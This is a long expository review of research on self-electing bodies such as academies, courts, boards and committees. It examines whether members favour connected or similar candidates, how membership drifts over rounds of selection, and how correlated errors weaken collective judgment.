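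Connected winners had weaker records than unconnected ones, which is evidence against the explanation that fellows favored people from their home town because they privately knew them to be unusually good. Connected and unconnected nominees had similar records, with median h-indexes of 4 and 4.5 respectively. (A scientist has an h-index of 4 if four of her papers have at least four citations each, but she does not have five papers with at least five.) Among those elected, the medians were 4.5 for connected winners and 10 for unconnected ones. Connected winners were also about half as likely to have written a paper with more than 100 citations.

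The connected candidates who won the final vote tended to have worse records than the connected candidates who reached it. Fisman and colleagues speculate that senior fellows preferred the weaker candidates from their home-town network because they worried that abler newcomers would displace them within it.

In China, a shared home town is a common basis for exchanging favours, so a fellow who helps a candidate from his city may expect something in return. Candidates gained no consistent advantage from having attended the same university as a committee member, so the fellows were not favouring people like themselves in every respect. Expected favours may explain the results better than a preference for similar people does.

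The favours could be valuable. Election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president, and universities received about $9.5 million a year in extra government funding for each fellow they employed. One railway official spent nearly half of the roughly $7.5 million he had taken in bribes trying to buy election to the Academy of Sciences. He missed by one vote, although he had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

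The effect on the academies' overall quality was modest, because few candidates had a home-town connection to a fellow judging them. Fisman and colleagues calculate that stopping fellows from judging candidates from their home town would have raised the share of new fellows with a highly cited paper by only 2.7 percentage points. They measured only this kind of favouritism, and other kinds may have added to the effect. When they compare the same candidate's chances across different elections, the estimated effect of a home-town connection on those chances stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant.

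In the elections before 2007, connected candidates were elected about two-thirds more often than unconnected ones. From 2007, that advantage almost disappeared. That year the academies raised the share of votes needed for election from half to two-thirds, and two national newspapers began printing the candidates' names. Either change could explain the drop. Bao and Huang (2024), in *Gender-specific favoritism in science*, also found that some social connections led to favouritism in a decade of elections to the academies.

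### When a shared home town hurts

Home-town ties seem to have the opposite effect in selection for China's Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared candidates from the same city, or the same college, at times when a sitting member came from there and times when none did. Sharing a home town or a college with a sitting member lowered a candidate's chance of selection by 5 to 9 percentage points.

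The penalty was much larger when the connected member was junior. Fisman and colleagues think this points to competition inside factions, since a junior member has more to fear from a newcomer with the same base of support. An unwritten quota on members from any one place fits the evidence less well. Under a quota, a member's retirement should open a seat for someone from his city, but the penalty was just as large when the connected member was about to retire.

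This result fits neither of the main theories well. Kanter would expect leaders with so much at stake to want people they find predictable. Closure theory explains why members guard their positions, but usually against people unlike themselves, whereas here the closest substitute for a member was someone from the same place. The study did not examine shared workplaces, as earlier research had, so people who had worked together may still have helped each other.

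### Old advisers on Spanish committees

A lottery in Spain gives stronger evidence about cause. In the 1990s, Spanish universities gave 93% of their tenured posts to people who already worked there. To make promotion fairer, the government introduced national examinations in 2002, and officials chose the seven members of each committee at random from all eligible professors.

Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used these draws to measure the effect of knowing a committee member. Two candidates might each have one co-author among the eligible professors, but only one of those co-authors is drawn for a committee. Over many such pairs, any difference in success must come from the draw. The data cover 967 examinations and more than 31,000 applications, of which about 11% succeeded.

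| Link to a committee member | Rise in chance of promotion |
|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 points (78%) |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points (35%) |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on the same thesis committee | 2 points (19%) |
| Indirect tie, such as having had the same adviser | No significant effect |

The last row matters for the question of likeness. Two people who trained under the same professor probably have similar methods and tastes in research, but sharing a professor with a committee member did not detectably help a candidate. Candidates benefited when a committee member knew them.

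Members with a very close personal connection to a candidate were supposed to withdraw. Of 832 professors drawn to judge their own former doctoral students, 22 withdrew. Evaluators with better research records were no more impartial than the rest. Connections helped strong candidates more than weak ones, perhaps because it is easier to argue for a friend with a respectable record.

Zinovyeva and Bagues also looked at what the successful candidates published over the next five years. Those with a weak tie on the committee did somewhat better than the others, and clearly better among those promoted to associate professor, who had shorter records when they were examined. This suggests that their acquaintances on the committee had noticed real promise, much as Li's grant reviewers could judge work close to their own. But successful candidates who had an adviser, co-author or colleague on the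 committee did worse than others both before and after promotion.

In the 2015 version, Zinovyeva and Bagues again conclude that bias outweighed better information among these close connections. Advisers may have known about other virtues, such as good teaching or willingness to help colleagues, but Zinovyeva and Bagues argue in the 2012 version that such virtues would have to be implausibly important to explain the whole advantage. *Promotion through Connections* reanalyses the same examinations and shows that the lottery alone is not enough to separate favours from information. Researchers must also make some fairly mild assumptions about how each varies with a candidate's visible record.

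The drum also made favouritism depend on luck, since a candidate's adviser might not be drawn. In a body where all sitting members take part in every election, a candidate with a friend among them always has that friend's help.

### India's judges choose judges

India's higher courts are a strong example of a profession filling its own top posts. Under the constitution, the president appoints judges after consulting senior judges, and until the 1990s the government could reject their advice. In 1993, the Supreme Court ruled that the judges' view should prevail. In 1998, it settled that the Chief Justice and the four next most senior judges, a group known as the collegium, would choose new members of the Supreme Court. The collegium's power therefore comes from the court's own rulings. In 2015, the court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given ministers and outsiders a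 part in the choice.

The chief justice of each High Court, the level below the Supreme Court, proposes names for that court. The government then appoints only people whom the Supreme Court's collegium recommends, according to the law minister's statement in Deccan Herald's *Three of four High Court judges upper castes*.

Most of those appointed come from the upper castes. The Wire's *Nearly 80% of High Court Judges Appointed From 2021-26 Are Upper Castes* (2026) gives official figures for the 593 High Court judges appointed between January 2021 and January 2026:

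| Group | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes (Dalits, whom others once treated as untouchable) | 26 | 4.4% |
| Scheduled Tribes (indigenous peoples) | 14 | 2.4% |
| Other Backward Classes (a large set of other disadvantaged castes) | 80 | 13.5% |
| Religious minorities | 37 | 6.2% |
| Everyone else | 436 | 73.5% |

The headline's "nearly 80%" seems to include the religious minorities as upper caste. Without them, the share is about 74%. Women were 96 of the 593, or 16%.

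Earlier official figures are similar. According to an answer to the Parliament of India (2024), 499 of the 661 judges appointed since 2018 were in the general category, which excludes the disadvantaged groups. By March 2025 the number was 551 of 715, according to Scroll's *77% of High Court judges appointed since 2018 from upper castes*. LiveLaw's *Since 2018, 108 Women, 161 Persons From SC/ST/OBC Categories* (2025) reports 108 women among 698 judges. Candidates report their own backgrounds. The constitution does not reserve places in these courts for any caste, as ThePrint notes, so neither the collegium nor the government has a quota to meet.

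These figures show that the judges come from a narrow part of Indian society, but they don't show why. India's 2011 census put the Scheduled Castes at about 17% of the population. If they were also 17% of the people eligible for a High Court seat, selection without regard to caste would have produced about 100 judges from these castes, and a total of 26 would be strong evidence of a flaw in the selection. But a High Court judge needs ten years as a judicial officer or as an advocate in a High Court. If the Scheduled Castes made up only 5% of people with that experience, 26 judges would be close to the expected 30, and the injustice would lie mostly in who gets to become an established lawyer.

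Ministers might have chosen judges from an equally narrow range of social backgrounds. Comparing the present system with the one before 1993 would also help to test this, but the official data on social background begin in 2018.

A better test would use changes in the collegium's membership. Seats go by seniority and judges retire at a fixed age, so these changes have little to do with the next set of candidates. If lawyers from a particular community were chosen more often when a judge from that community sat in the collegium, this would be evidence of favouritism much like the evidence from Chinese cities. Because so few members come from disadvantaged castes, though, collecting enough cases might take decades.

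### Mostly male academies that elect women

The best evidence against a general preference for similar people comes from two American honorary societies whose members nominate and elect new members, the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. *Gender gaps at the academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023) covers their elections in psychology, economics and mathematics from 1960 to 2019.

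The academies keep their nominations secret, so Card and colleagues had to build the pool of candidates themselves. They listed everyone who had published in the 13 to 16 leading journals of each field and was not yet a member, and counted each person's publications and citations year by year. They then estimated how likely women were to be elected compared with men who had similar records.

In the 1960s and 1970s, a woman in psychology was about half as likely to be elected as a comparable man. Women also appeared less likely to be elected in economics and mathematics, but there were so few women in those fields that Card and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. From 2010 to 2019, a woman was about 3.7 times as likely to be elected as a comparable man in psychology, and 8.3 times as likely in economics. Women also had a large advantage in mathematics.

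In economics, the share of women among new members began to rise sharply around 2010 and eventually reached 30% at the National Academy and 55% at the American Academy. Women remained under 5% of economists with at least 15 articles in the leading journals, so a larger supply of qualified women can't explain the rise.

Both academies had elected mostly men for decades, so most of their members were men. If these men had favoured their own sex, women should have needed better records than men to be elected.

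Card and colleagues point out that if journals hold women to a higher standard, or other scientists cite them less than they deserve, a woman with the same record as a man will tend to be the better scientist. Members who knew this could have preferred her on merit. But for this to explain the whole gap, women's publications and citations would have to understate their work so much that members needed to add 73% to a woman's figures in psychology, 104% in economics and 245% in mathematics. Unfairness in publishing also seems unlikely to have grown fast enough to account for the change over time, so the members' attitudes probably changed as well.

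Women's advantage was largest in the fields with the fewest women. Card and colleagues suggest that members may have been aiming to elect men and women at similar rates, which takes a bigger boost in a field with few women. In a 2007 report, the National Academies had asked honorary societies to review how they elected members. The two academies hold separate elections, but Card and colleagues could not detect a difference in how they treated women. This suggests that the advantage came more from a change in the norms of American academic life than from a change in either academy's rules.

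The exact multiples are uncertain because the National Academy elected only 48 economists in this sample between 2000 and 2019, about seven of them women. The estimates also don't measure other kinds of similarity. An academy could elect many more women and still draw them from the same few departments as its men.

In the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, by contrast, women hold 14% of the seats, half their share among holders of the country's research productivity scholarships, according to *Underrepresentation of women in the senior levels of Brazilian science*. The scholarship holders are a reasonable comparison group, but the academy's members were elected over many years, and its recent choices may be more balanced. *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China* reports that women won 13 of the 103 academy places that went to biomedical scientists between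 2015 and 2024. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the Chinese academies favoured men.

University departments also largely choose their own colleagues. Cook (2026), in *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, matched faculty at the top 100 American departments in each of four fields. Among faculty in posts of similar prestige, Chinese men had more citations than other men, which suggests they had to meet a higher standard, while Chinese women had fewer citations than other women. A simple preference for people of one's own ethnicity would presumably have hurt both Chinese men and Chinese women. The evidence is indirect because it covers only people who got posts, not everyone who applied, and citations are a rough measure of merit.

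### More women on the committee

People often propose putting more women on selection committees so that women candidates are judged more fairly. This assumes that selectors favour their own sex. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, tested the assumption with about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, where a lottery chose each field's judges from the eligible professors.

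In Italy, 38% of men and 35% of women qualified. In Spain, 12% of men and 11% of women did. After adjusting for candidates' publications, Bagues and colleagues found that women were still about 1.5 percentage points less likely to qualify in both countries.

Adding a woman to the committee did not close this gap. In Italy, where committees had five members, it widened the gap by between 0.4 and 3.3 points. In Spain, where they had seven, the effect was somewhere between narrowing the gap by 0.5 points and widening it by 1 point. Committees with more women did not choose better candidates either, judged by the candidates' earlier publications or, in Spain, by what they published over the next five years.

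Italy publishes how each committee member voted, so Bagues and colleagues could compare the votes of men and women. Women on mixed committees were slightly more favourable to women candidates than the men were, but the difference could easily be chance. Men became harsher towards women candidates once a woman joined the committee. Bagues and colleagues suggest two reasons. Her presence may have made the men more conscious of being men, which recalls how the majorities Kanter studied exaggerated what they had in common. Or the men may have felt that including a woman already showed that the committee was fair, and so worried less about being fair themselves.

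Very few of these committees had a majority of women, so the results mainly show the effect of adding one or two women to a group of men. Committees made up mostly of women might behave differently. The remaining gap of about 1.5 points may come from a bias that men and women share, which this method can't detect, or from differences between candidates that don't show up in their publications.

### Boards that stop at two

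Company boards are under pressure to appoint women, and many seem to respond by copying each other. In *Diversity Thresholds*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) examined the boards of the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, and then ran four experiments. They proposed that people who expect outsiders to scrutinise their group try to match the diversity of similar groups to make a good impression.

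At the time, the usual number of women on these boards was two. Significantly more boards had exactly two women than chance would produce, and the excess was larger at more visible companies. *Diversity Thresholds* calls this "twokenism".

Some bunching at two women would happen by chance. If each of nine seats had a 20% chance of going to a woman, about 30% of boards would have exactly two women, 30% would have one and 18% would have three. Finding clearly more than 30% of boards with exactly two women is the sign of a target. It suggests that boards tried harder to find a woman when they had fewer than their peers, and then stopped trying.

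Chang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against a preference for similar people than the academies' elections are. Directors with no preference might copy their peers to avoid criticism, but so might directors who would rather appoint men, adding women only until nobody could single out their board. Either way, a board's behaviour depends on how many women it already has. Researchers could conclude that directors favour women if they studied only boards with one woman, or the opposite if they studied only boards with two.

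### What separates the cases

Two of the studies cover the same Spanish examination committees, so their results can be compared unusually directly. A candidate's chances rose by 78% if her adviser or co-author sat on the committee, but adding another woman to the committee made almost no difference to how women did. The professors evidently favoured people they knew much more than people of their own sex.

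Ties can still disadvantage women. Female candidates in Spain had fewer connections than men and benefited less from close ones. Favouring friends can therefore produce a body of similar people even if nobody prefers similar people as such. Ties had little effect on the overall gender gap in the national examinations because few candidates had a connection on the committee that judged them. But in a small body whose members pick from people they know, almost every serious candidate may have a connection. In Spain, connections were more common in small disciplines, and close ones were more valuable there. Most self-electing bodies are probably more like those disciplines, so the reassuring results on sex may not apply to them.

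Public scrutiny also seems to matter, but mostly for traits that outsiders can see. Anyone can count the women on a list of new directors, but it takes research to find out who comes from the same home town or once worked in the same laboratory. This may partly explain why American academies and boards changed their behaviour towards women first. Private ties can also stop giving candidates an advantage, as home-town ties did in China, although the new voting rule may have contributed more to that change than newspaper coverage.

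Transparency did not solve the problem in Italy. Its examinations were the more open of the two, with every member's assessment online, yet Italy was where adding a woman to the committee made things worse for women. In both countries, having a co-author or colleague on the committee still improved a candidate's chances. Committee members can often find respectable reasons for their decisions when they know that outsiders will read them.

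Members' expectations of a newcomer probably explain some of the rest. A former student may be grateful, and a fellow from the same town may return a favour. But for a junior member of the Politburo, someone with the same regional base is a rival. Similarity can therefore help or hurt a candidate depending on whether members expect an ally or a competitor, and counting shared traits would not capture this difference.

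| Evidence | Likeness or tie | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westphal and Zajac, company boards | Demographic profile | Powerful chief executives against powerful boards | New directors resembled the stronger side |
| Fisman and colleagues, China's academies | Home town | Candidates with and without a tie to the committee | Chance of election 39% higher on average over 2001–2013, though the advantage virtually disappeared from 2007 |
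| Fisman and colleagues, Politburo | Home town or college | Candidates from the same place, with and without a tie | Chance of selection 5 to 9 points lower |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues, Spain | Personal acquaintance | Committees drawn by lottery | Chance of promotion 19% to 78% higher |
| The Wire, India's High Courts | Caste | None with eligible lawyers | About 74% from outside the disadvantaged castes, tribes and minorities; cause unknown |
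| Card and colleagues, American academies | Sex | Men and women with similar records | Women at least three times as likely to be elected in the 2010s |
| Bagues and colleagues, Italy and Spain | Sex | Committees drawn by lottery | An extra woman did not help women candidates |
| Chang and colleagues, company boards | Sex | Actual numbers of women against chance | Too many boards with exactly two women |

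## Does the likeness grow with each round of selection?

Each new member of a self-electing body helps to choose the next one. If members favour people like themselves, the body grows more uniform with each round of selection under some rules, but not in general. A body whose majority strongly prefers its own type can still settle at a mixed membership, and a body can become completely uniform even though neither type of member has an advantage.

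### Copying the present members

Suppose a body has nine seats and two types of member. Members leave one at a time, and each is equally likely to be next. A randomly drawn member then finds a replacement, always of their own type, perhaps because members know only people of their own type. The member drawn may be the one leaving, as when someone recommends their own successor.

If a body has four members of type A and five of type B, the member who leaves is an A with probability 4/9, and so is the newcomer. The number of As stays the same on average, but in any one body it rises and falls by chance. If it reaches zero or nine, it stays there, because no one is left to bring in the missing type.

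Population geneticists call this the Moran process, and use it to study how a gene variant can take over a population, or vanish from it, by luck alone. If i of a body's N members are of one type, that type ends up with every seat with probability i/N. The average number of replacements until the body is uniform is

N × [(N − i) × (1/(N−1) + 1/(N−2) + … + 1/(N−i)) + i × (1/(i+1) + 1/(i+2) + … + 1/(N−1))]

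For nine seats initially split four to five, this gives 9 × [5 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5) + 4 × (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8)], or about 51 replacements. If members serve nine years on average, one seat opens each year and the body takes about half a century to become uniform. If they serve three years, it takes about 17 years. A body of 90 with the same split would need about 5,500 replacements, or roughly 550 years if members serve nine years. This kind of drift therefore matters mainly for small bodies.

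The type that lost all its seats had picked its own kind as consistently as the type that won them, although someone who came across the uniform board might well conclude that one type had shut out the other.

### Filling some seats blindly

Suppose members fill a share m of vacancies from the candidate pool without regard to type, and fill the rest by copying as before. Each replacement then closes m/9 of the gap between the body's expected make-up and the pool's. With m at 20%, half the gap closes in about 31 replacements. If the pool is evenly split and all nine members start out alike, their type's expected share falls from 100% to 75% in that time.

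| Share of vacancies filled blindly | Replacements until half the expected gap closes | Share of the time that all nine are alike, in the long run, with an even pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 100% |
| 5% | 124 | 58% |
| 20% | 31 | 18% |
| 50% | 12 | 3% |
| All | 6 | 0.4% |

The last column shows why averages can mislead. If a hundred bodies each filled a fifth of their seats blindly, their combined membership would eventually match the pool, but at any moment about 18 of them would be uniform, some all of one type and some all of the other. A researcher who looked only at the combined membership would not detect the uniform bodies.

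### A preference that levels off

A constant preference, by contrast, moves the majority towards a fixed size. Suppose a nine-seat body chooses from an evenly split pool, and whichever type has the majority fills each vacancy with its own type with probability 3/4, regardless of who left. That type's expected number of seats then moves towards 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. If it starts with five seats, it gets halfway there in about six replacements. It then stays near 6.75 for as long as it keeps the majority, which is about 59 replacements on average. Eventually, a run of departures gives the majority to the other type, which then favours its own type in the same way.

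Under this rule, all nine members are alike only about 8% of the time, less than half as often as in the body that copies its members but fills a fifth of its seats blindly, even though the copying favours neither type overall. So a uniform membership and a strong collective preference can each occur without the other.

The likeness would keep growing if the preference grew with the majority, so that a majority of eight chose its own type more often than a majority of five. Whether that is realistic depends on why members prefer their own type. If they want pleasant company, the preference could grow, because a majority of eight may find a single outsider more awkward than a majority of five would. A majority of eight has less reason to prefer its own type if the aim is to win votes, since it is already unlikely to lose them.

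### Members who think ahead

In these examples, nobody considers how a newcomer will vote. Game theorists have studied members who do, and found that they sometimes reject people they like. *Voting for Voters*, by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, models a society with a fixed set of founders and candidates. It lasts for a known number of periods, and nobody leaves. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. In the simplest version, each member gains one point for every period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than one for every period with an enemy. Everyone knows who likes whom.

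If there is only one election, members can simply vote for their friends. With several, a member may put off admitting a friend who would go on to admit the member's enemies, or may even vote for an enemy. In one of the paper's examples, a founder has five friends, each of whom has a friend the founder dislikes. If he admits his five friends at once, they bring in those five people in the next period. The newcomers all want another candidate, D, whom the founder's friends dislike, but they don't vote for D because D would bring in E, whom the newcomers dislike.

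So the founder admits E along with his friends at the start. Once E is inside, the five others would have no reason to keep D out, so the founder's friends, who don't want D, leave the five outside until the last period. If a friend counts as one point and an enemy as minus one, the founder gets 11 points over the four periods, but only 4 if he admits just his friends at the start.

This kind of caution depends on people having friends whose friends they dislike. Barberà and colleagues show that if a friend's friends are always one's own friends, there is an equilibrium in which everybody votes for their friends. This condition holds when people like each other for sharing a single trait. If the engineers on a board want more engineers, they needn't worry about whom the next engineer will bring in, so thinking ahead gives them no reason to vote against one. Members who like one another for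 many different reasons have more reason to be careful.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, give a more general reason for members to refuse a good candidate. They show that people often resist a change that would benefit the group because of the further changes it would lead to, and that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives many members prefer are unstable.

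Suppose a club's three founders all want to expand it to five members. The two newcomers would improve the club's work, but they would also persuade one founder to support expanding again, to nine. The other two founders would rather stay at three than grow to nine. If they foresee this, they will vote to stay at three, and the club will turn down two people everybody wanted. An observer could easily mistake this for dislike of the newcomers.

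An earlier paper, *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999), treated the electorate as changing with each vote. Its examples include NATO, trade unions and workers' cooperatives.

### When does a majority discriminate?

*Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) contains the model closest to the nine-seat body. In each period, one randomly chosen member leaves, and the others choose a replacement by majority vote from two candidates, one of each type. Members value talented colleagues and colleagues of their own type, but they value talent more. They also look ahead, so they care who will control later appointments.

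In a body of ten, nine members are left to vote after each departure. If half the candidates of each type are talented, the outsider is better in a quarter of cases, the majority's own candidate is better in another quarter, and the two are equal in the other half. A majority that always takes the better candidate and settles ties in favour of its own type will choose its own type three times in four. This is the same rate as in the body that hovered near 6.75, so a body can reach that level of likeness without ever turning down a better candidate.

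Moisson and Tirole find that in their basic model the majority sacrifices talent, if at all, only when its lead is as small as possible. If a majority of five against four admits an outsider, the body becomes five against five, and the majority may lose control at the next departure. It may therefore choose a mediocre candidate of its own type over a talented outsider. A majority of six against three is safe for the moment and takes the talented outsider. A majority that behaves this way never loses control, although the body stays mixed.

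The preference in this model is strongest when the two types are nearly equal in number, and it weakens as the majority grows. That would stop the likeness from building up round after round. But the result depends on how members value similar colleagues. Moisson and Tirole find that larger majorities may discriminate more than small ones if each additional similar colleague is worth more than the last.

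Members who expect to stay longer are also more likely to protect their majority, because they will benefit from control for longer. A majority that can't be sure how people will vote, or whether they will turn up, may discriminate even with a comfortable lead, to have votes to spare. Losing control also matters less to a majority that expects the other side to treat it fairly afterwards. The same body can therefore settle into either fair selection or entrenchment, depending on what the majority expects. Where both are possible, every member is better off with fair selection.

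This theory is useful because, unlike a simple dislike of outsiders, it predicts that a board split five to four will discriminate more than a board split eight to one with a similar pool of candidates. But the prediction holds only if members vote along the lines of the trait that divides them. A board of five men and four women, for example, could have never split by sex in a vote.

### The outsider who never gains control

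In *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, Cai, Feng and Weng (2018) model a body of three in which the majority type shares a reward, such as research money or the best offices, among its own members. In each period, all three members vote on candidates who differ in type and quality, and then one of the three, drawn at random, retires.

In an earlier version, Cai and Feng describe two outcomes under majority voting. If the reward is small compared with the gains from finding good candidates, the majority discriminates but still admits excellent outsiders, and control sometimes changes hands. If the reward is large, two members of one type reject every candidate of the other type, however good. They call this a glass ceiling equilibrium, because the type that starts in power stays there forever.

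The body doesn't become permanently uniform even then. Three members of the same type can safely admit one outsider, since their type will still have a majority. When the total reward is fixed, they gain by doing so, because two people then share it instead of three. In an online appendix, Cai, Feng and Weng (2017) also solve a version in which each majority member gets a fixed amount, which removes this incentive. Their solution implies that the body has three members of the same type about 44% of the time and one outsider the other 56%. Its membership would make it look fairly open, since it repeatedly admits outsiders, but none of them ever has a say in how the reward is divided.

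The permanent lock depends on the assumption that candidate quality has an upper limit. Without one, according to the appendix, some outsider will eventually be good enough for the majority to admit despite the risk of losing control. The quality of real candidates presumably does have a limit, but real boards also have a limited ability to calculate what control is worth over many future appointments.

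Cai and colleagues also found that requiring unanimity serves the body better in the long run than majority voting. Members who search bear the burden of a longer search, while later members get much of the benefit, so they tend to settle for someone too soon. If each type can veto the other's candidates, both have to find better candidates, so a moderate amount of conflict can help the body.

### How the voting rule changes the membership

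Unanimity has a very different effect if members judge candidates only by opinion. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) places every member and candidate on a line from 0 to 1, which might represent left and right in politics. Two candidates appear at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and each member votes for the one closer to their own position.

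In the first model, the group grows and nobody leaves. Under majority rule, the candidate closer to the median member wins. The median eventually moves to the middle of the line, whatever opinions the founders held, and members cluster around it. In the long run, three-quarters of members come from the middle half of the line, compared with half of the candidates. Members are therefore more alike than candidates, but they still hold a range of opinions.

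"Eventually" may be a very long time, however. Alon and colleagues give a rough calculation in which a group whose median opinion starts at 0.4 reaches about 0.45 after ten doublings in size. A club that started with ten members would by then have more than 10,000.

Alon and colleagues show that if admission requires every member to prefer the same candidate, even a group of moderates ends up admitting only extremists. If the members' positions on a line range from 0.2 to 0.8, they will disagree about most pairs of candidates, because those on the left prefer one and those on the right prefer the other. They agree only if both candidates are far out towards the same end, and then, as *Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power* (2018) explains, the milder of the two gets in. He may still be more extreme than any present member, in which case the group covers more of the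 line and will agree even less often, and only on candidates who are closer still to one end.

A founder with a veto can do even worse. Suppose he sits at 1, and the group considers only the candidate closer to him, who must also win the support of more than half the members. Most members prefer that candidate only when both candidates are well towards 0. The newcomers therefore come from that end, which makes the next ones likely to be even closer to 0. The group ends up admitting only people close to 0, although the founder could have blocked every one of them.

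These results depend on members always comparing two candidates and never voting against both. A founder who could see where the group was heading would presumably use his veto differently. The results still show that members can each vote for the candidate most like themselves and produce a group that resembles none of them.

Alon and colleagues also studied committees of fixed size, where the other members choose between a member whose term has ended and a possible replacement. They considered the worst case, in which someone picks the candidates to push the committee as far as possible from its original opinions. Under majority rule, the committee can move any distance, one small step at a time. If a replacement needs even one vote more than a simple majority, there is a limit to how far the committee can move, and higher thresholds make the limit tighter. But once the threshold is above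 three-quarters, a member can become impossible to remove if his opinions lie between those of two opposed groups that can never agree on a replacement.

### Who applies and who leaves

Members' choices only partly determine how a group's membership changes. In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more alike through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, organisations choose those who seem to fit, and people who turn out not to fit leave. Jackson and Chung (2008) explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that he thought an organisation's behaviour depends fundamentally on the attributes of its people, so this cycle would shape what the organisation does as well as who works there.

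Attrition alone can have as much effect as biased selection. If a nine-seat body chooses members from an even pool without regard to type, but members of one type stay only half as long as the others, it will have six of one type and three of the other on average. A two-to-one preference in selection produces the same result. When attrition is the cause, studying the elections would reveal no bias, and reforming the election rules would not help much.

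The evidence for Schneider's theory is mixed. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Personality differed significantly between organisations, meaning that managers in the same organisation were more alike than managers in general. With so many managers, though, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

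Part of the likeness may also come from the work. If accountants have similar personalities, an accountancy firm will have similar staff even if it ignores personality when hiring. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations. They found that people in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities, as did people in the same occupation. This is a reason to compare people in the same occupation before attributing their likeness to the organisation.

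Tests of the separate stages have been less favourable. *Do People Make the Place?* examined people who had offers from the same two organisations and accepted one of them. The two groups of recruits differed in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between likeness in personality and leaving.

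Personality may be the wrong trait to look at. Arthur and colleagues' review found that people who shared their organisation's values were more likely to stay, though this rests on only five results. If so, attrition would matter more in a campaigning charity, where members argue about values, than in a body that mostly discusses accounts. Trustees also have less to lose by leaving than employees do, since most are unpaid.

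### Evidence from several rounds

The best test of whether likeness grows with each round of selection would be to follow many organisations with similar candidate pools and measure whether gaining a member of one type makes the next appointment more likely to go to that type. Comparing organisations at a single moment isn't enough, because each might have been founded by people who were already alike and stayed about as uniform since. Showing that an organisation has become more uniform isn't enough either, because its candidate pool may have changed.

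The studies of Chinese elections come closest to answering this question, and their results differ. In the science academies, candidates had an advantage when a committee member came from the same city, mostly before 2007, and this kind of feedback could make likeness grow. But ordinary fellows gave candidates from their city no such advantage, so winning a seat did not by itself help the next candidate from that city. In the Politburo, sharing a home town with a member hurt a candidate's chances, which would tend to keep the membership mixed.

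The longest data series, on the two American academies, is evidence against growing likeness, at least on sex. If their mostly male members had chosen new members only to match the existing membership, the later rise in the election of women would have been extremely unlikely. The rise also shows a weakness of models with fixed preferences, which leave out changes in members' attitudes.

That is little evidence for a question about many generations of members, and it comes from large academies and a ruling party rather than small boards, where the Moran process would work fastest. Small boards also produce data slowly. With one vacancy a year and 20% of selections made blind, a nine-seat board would take about 30 years to close half the gap with its pool. Researchers would also need to follow more than one board, since any single board's membership could move the other way by chance.

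## Do members who are alike oversee worse?

Members who are alike can oversee worse for two reasons. They may all make the same mistakes, so that nine people judge little better than two or three. Or they may be too loyal to the people they supervise to act on what they see. Studies of company boards give fairly good evidence that loyalty weakens supervision. The evidence that groups of one sex or ethnicity judge worse is much weaker, and whether they do seems to depend on why the members came together.

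Favouritism can also leave a body with less able members, as it did in China's science academies, but that could happen even if the members were quite unlike one another.

### Mistakes that members share

Suppose nine members of a safety committee each estimate how long a cooling pipe will last, and the committee takes the average. If their errors are independent, some will guess too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. But if they all trained under the same engineer, they may all be too optimistic about the same kind of pipe, and averaging can't remove their shared error.

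If n members are equally accurate and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their judgments is as precise as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent members. With a correlation of 0.3, nine members are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent members.

| Correlation between members' errors | 3 members count as | 9 members count as | 30 members count as | Limit, however many members |
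|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, replacing one of the nine with an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs improves the committee more than adding 21 members of the same kind. The replacement raises the effective number from 2.65 to 3.14, while the additions raise it to 3.09.

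The outsider can be less accurate than the others and still improve the average, as long as her typical error is less than about 2.4 times theirs. If the members' errors were already independent, though, any less accurate replacement would make the average worse. So the case for accepting a less expert outsider depends on how much the members' mistakes overlap, which they may find hard to judge.

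Shared mistakes also make majority votes less accurate. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong and vote independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If all nine instead follow the same source on 30% of questions, and that source is also right 70% of the time, their votes have a correlation of 0.3. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, roughly as often as that of five independent members. Even a majority of a million such voters would be wrong on 9% of questions.

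*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) extended the theorem to voters who are not independent. As a group grows, its majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the average correlation between votes is small enough. Kaniovski (2008) showed that adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less reliable until it passes a certain size.

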